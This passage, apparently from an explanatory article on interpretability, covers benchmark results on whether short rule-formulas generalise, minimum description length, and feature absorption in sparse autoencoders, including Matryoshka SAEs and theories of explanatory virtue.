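| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7% | 86.8% | 20.6% | 79.5% | 11.0% | 4.7% |

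Across the ten models compared on the full-observation task, formulas near the length of the hidden rule matched 77% to 98% of new worlds, and longer ones matched 7% to 73%. Part of this gap exists because the first group includes exact copies of the hidden rule, which always match. Long answers might also come mainly from harder problems. Batzoglou therefore compared different models' answers to the same problem and left out the exact copies. Compact formulas then matched 86.9% of new worlds and bloated ones 12.5%. The compact formula did better on 92% of these problems and worse on 3%. A broader comparison, between the shortest and longest correct answers to each problem, gave a smaller gap of 36 percentage points.

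The contrastive results are much less encouraging. GPT-5.2 solved more of these problems than any other model, but even its compact answers matched only 7.2% of new YES worlds. A single wrong object spoils a match, and the figure doesn't separate missed members from false alarms. But GPT-5.2's compact answers matched 88.7% on the full-observation task, which uses the same strict standard. Ruling out some wrong rules therefore did not ensure coverage or distinctness on new cases.

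Shortness can't identify the right formula when several short formulas fit the evidence, as one contrastive problem shows. The hidden rule has 18 symbols and doesn't mention R. GPT-5.2 answered "has property Q or an R-arrow to something", and Grok 4 answered "has property P or an R-arrow to something". Both answers have eight symbols, and both pass. Batzoglou chose the YES worlds so that between two and four known wrong rules would fit all of them. A formula passes a NO world if it differs from the marks on at least one object.

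The same was true of the newer models in the study. GPT-5.4 solved about as many full-observation problems as GPT-5.2 and gave fewer bloated answers (on 11.5% of problems, down from 24.3%). But its compact answers to contrastive problems matched only 12.1% of new YES worlds. A more capable model might find short formulas more often, but it would still have to guess which of them was the hidden rule.

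### What if the truth is long?

The main objection to relying on these results is that the hidden rules were short by design. Batzoglou built them from about 200 templates, so an answer with 25 more symbols than the rule was likely to contain conditions that weren't part of the rule. The benchmark therefore can't show how often correct explanations are short in general.

A network's concepts may not have short descriptions, because training rewards correct outputs whether or not people have words for the steps in between. For example, the correct explanation of a polysemantic unit may have to be a list of the unrelated things it responds to.

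If two explanations fit the data equally well, the shorter one is still more likely to be right. But competing labels for a unit rarely fit equally well, because the shorter one usually has more exceptions. Which label minimum description length favours then depends on the amount of data. Suppose the pattern in the table of dogs and cats continues in ten times as many images. Naming an image now takes about 13 bits, and "dog or cat" has 20 exceptions instead of two, so its total rises from 40 bits to about 290. The exact formula still takes 60 bits, which is now the lowest total. With enough data, the method therefore favours any longer explanation whose additional conditions keep proving correct.

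### How a feature for "starts with S" comes to skip "short"

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A is for Absorption* that many SAE features have exceptions that their short labels leave out. They gave the language model Gemma 2 2B prompts that asked for the first letter of a word, and looked for SAE features that tracked each letter. One early-layer feature, with an F1-score of 0.81, looked like a detector for words that start with S. It was active on most such words but not on "short", where a second feature that responds to variants of "short" was active instead.

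The "short" feature represented the first letter in place of the main "starts with S" feature. Its direction pointed towards "starts with S" only about a fifth as much as the main feature's did, but the feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off strongly reduced the model's preference for the letter S. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. They named this pattern feature absorption.

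The cause is the penalty that keeps most SAE features inactive. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" by a direction s and the word "short" by a direction w at right angles to it. Since "short" always starts with S, the network's activations for that word contain s + w. The SAE can reproduce this sum in two ways:

| | "Starts with S" feature | "Short" feature | Total activation on "short" |
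|---|---|---|---|
| separate features | active, adds s | active, adds w | 2 |
| absorption | inactive | active, adds s + w | 1 |

Both reproduce the activations perfectly, but absorption halves the penalty on that word. If p is the share of inputs that have both properties and q is the share that have only the general one, the average total activation is 2p + q with separate features and p + q with absorption. Chanin and colleagues prove that, in this setting, every step towards absorption lowers the penalty without increasing the error. The proof assumes that the "short" feature's direction can grow longer. If every direction must have length 1, the combined feature needs an activation of √2 (about 1.41), which is still less than 2.

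They also trained a small SAE on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE learned a general feature that switched off whenever the specific one was present. Here p was 0.05 and q was 0.20, so full absorption reduces the average number of these two features active on an input from 0.30 to 0.25. The label for the general concept applies to 25% of inputs, but the feature is active on only 20%. The label's coverage is therefore still 1, while its distinctness is 0.8.

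The short label "starts with S" is therefore false of the SAE feature. It may still be true of something in the network, since a linear classifier trained on the same activations could recognise "short" as an S word. An accurate label would be "starts with S, except 'short'", with any other words that narrower features have taken over added to the exceptions. Sparsity shortens the description of each input, because fewer features are active, but it lengthens the accurate description of the general feature.

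Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and it was more common when the dictionary was larger or fewer features were active. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it counts only cases where the main feature is completely inactive and one other feature has a much larger effect than the rest. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing SAEs, extends the measure to partial absorption and to cases where several features absorb the main one.

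### SAE designs that reduce absorption

Allowing more active features is not a good solution, because it replaces a label's poor coverage with poor distinctness. In Chanin and colleagues' tests, the first-letter features of very sparse SAEs were seldom active on words starting with the wrong letter but missed many words starting with the right one. SAEs with many active features had the opposite fault.

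In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) changed how SAEs are trained to keep general features from missing specific cases. One of their ordinary SAEs, with 300 features, had a feature for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In a version with 1,000 features, "Lily" had its own feature, and the general feature no longer responded to it. A Matryoshka SAE contains several nested dictionaries, and training minimizes the sum of the errors each makes on its own. If the smallest dictionary contains the feature for female words but not the one for "Lily", the general feature has to respond to "Lily" to keep that dictionary's error down.

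This design greatly reduced absorption in Gemma 2 2B but made reconstruction slightly less accurate. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that separate training runs may still learn different features, so the design doesn't guarantee a unique dictionary.

Later work tries other ways to reduce absorption. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) describes a training method that disrupts the patterns of words occurring together that let the SAE merge features. The method consistently reduced absorption in the two language models tested. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the first-letter test to evaluate a design that learns a hierarchy of features, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from letters to families of concepts.

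The pressure for sparsity can also remove the specific features and keep the general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for this outcome, which is almost the reverse of Chanin and colleagues' meaning. Suppose an input involves k kinds of fruit, and each kind's direction is a shared "fruit" direction plus a part of its own with length α. If each active feature costs λ, the SAE has two simple options:

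- A separate feature for each fruit reproduces the input exactly and costs λk.
- A single "fruit" feature costs λ and leaves an error of α²k.

The single feature has a lower loss when λ is above α²k/(k − 1). With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two fruits and about 0.31 for five. Above it, "fruit" is a short and accurate label for the feature, but no feature distinguishes apples from pears. On artificial data, the switch between the two options came within 15% of the predicted threshold in all 30 settings tested. The formula compares only these two options, and a trained SAE can also learn a mixture of general and specific features.

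### Which kind of simplicity?

An SAE that absorbs features is simpler by one count and more complicated by another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish three measures of simplicity:

- Parsimony is the number of things an explanation mentions.
- Conciseness is the number of bits it takes to write the explanation down.
- Complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it.

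A list of every English word that starts with S scores badly on the first two measures. It scores much better on the third, because a short program could produce the list from a dictionary.

The usual SAE penalty is a form of parsimony because it favours few active features, but it ignores the size of the dictionary they come from. Specifying one feature takes about 14 bits with a dictionary of 16,000 and about 25 bits with one of 34 million. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that judging SAEs by description length instead of sparsity helped avoid unwanted feature splitting and gave a principled way to choose the dictionary's size.

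Counting bits wouldn't necessarily prevent absorption. If the code lists each active feature separately, two features still take twice as many bits as one. But a code based on which features occur together could leave out "starts with S" whenever it lists "short", because the first follows from the second. The general feature could then stay active without adding any bits.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat simplicity as one of several explanatory virtues, which they define as properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They draw these virtues from four schools in the philosophy of science. Accuracy is how well an explanation fits the data it was based on, and fruitfulness is how well it predicts new data. Unifying many observations and appealing to general laws are also virtues. An explanation counts as mechanistic only if it makes testable predictions and describes causes inside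 the network, so a label based only on activating texts would not qualify without further evidence.

They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between valid explanations. To show what accuracy alone achieves, they describe a complete record of every calculation the network performs on an input, which is exact, causal and testable but compresses nothing and predicts nothing new. Batzoglou's tests on new worlds measure fruitfulness, so the full-observation results are direct evidence that a simple explanation can also be fruitful, at least when the hidden rule is short.

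An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise the value of

log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data. With logarithms to base 2, −log(accuracy) is the number of bits needed to send the data to someone who already has the explanation. Maximising this expression is therefore the same as minimising the two-part message, if complexity is also measured in bits. "Starts with S" fails this test as a label for the feature that skips "short". Adding "except 'short'" costs a few words once, but it removes an error every time the word appears, so it improves the score as soon as the test data contain the word more than a few times.

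The framework doesn't specify how much of one virtue to give up for another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that accuracy and simplicity can conflict, and that researchers with different purposes may weigh them differently. They also regard the right measure of simplicity for explanations of neural networks as an open question.
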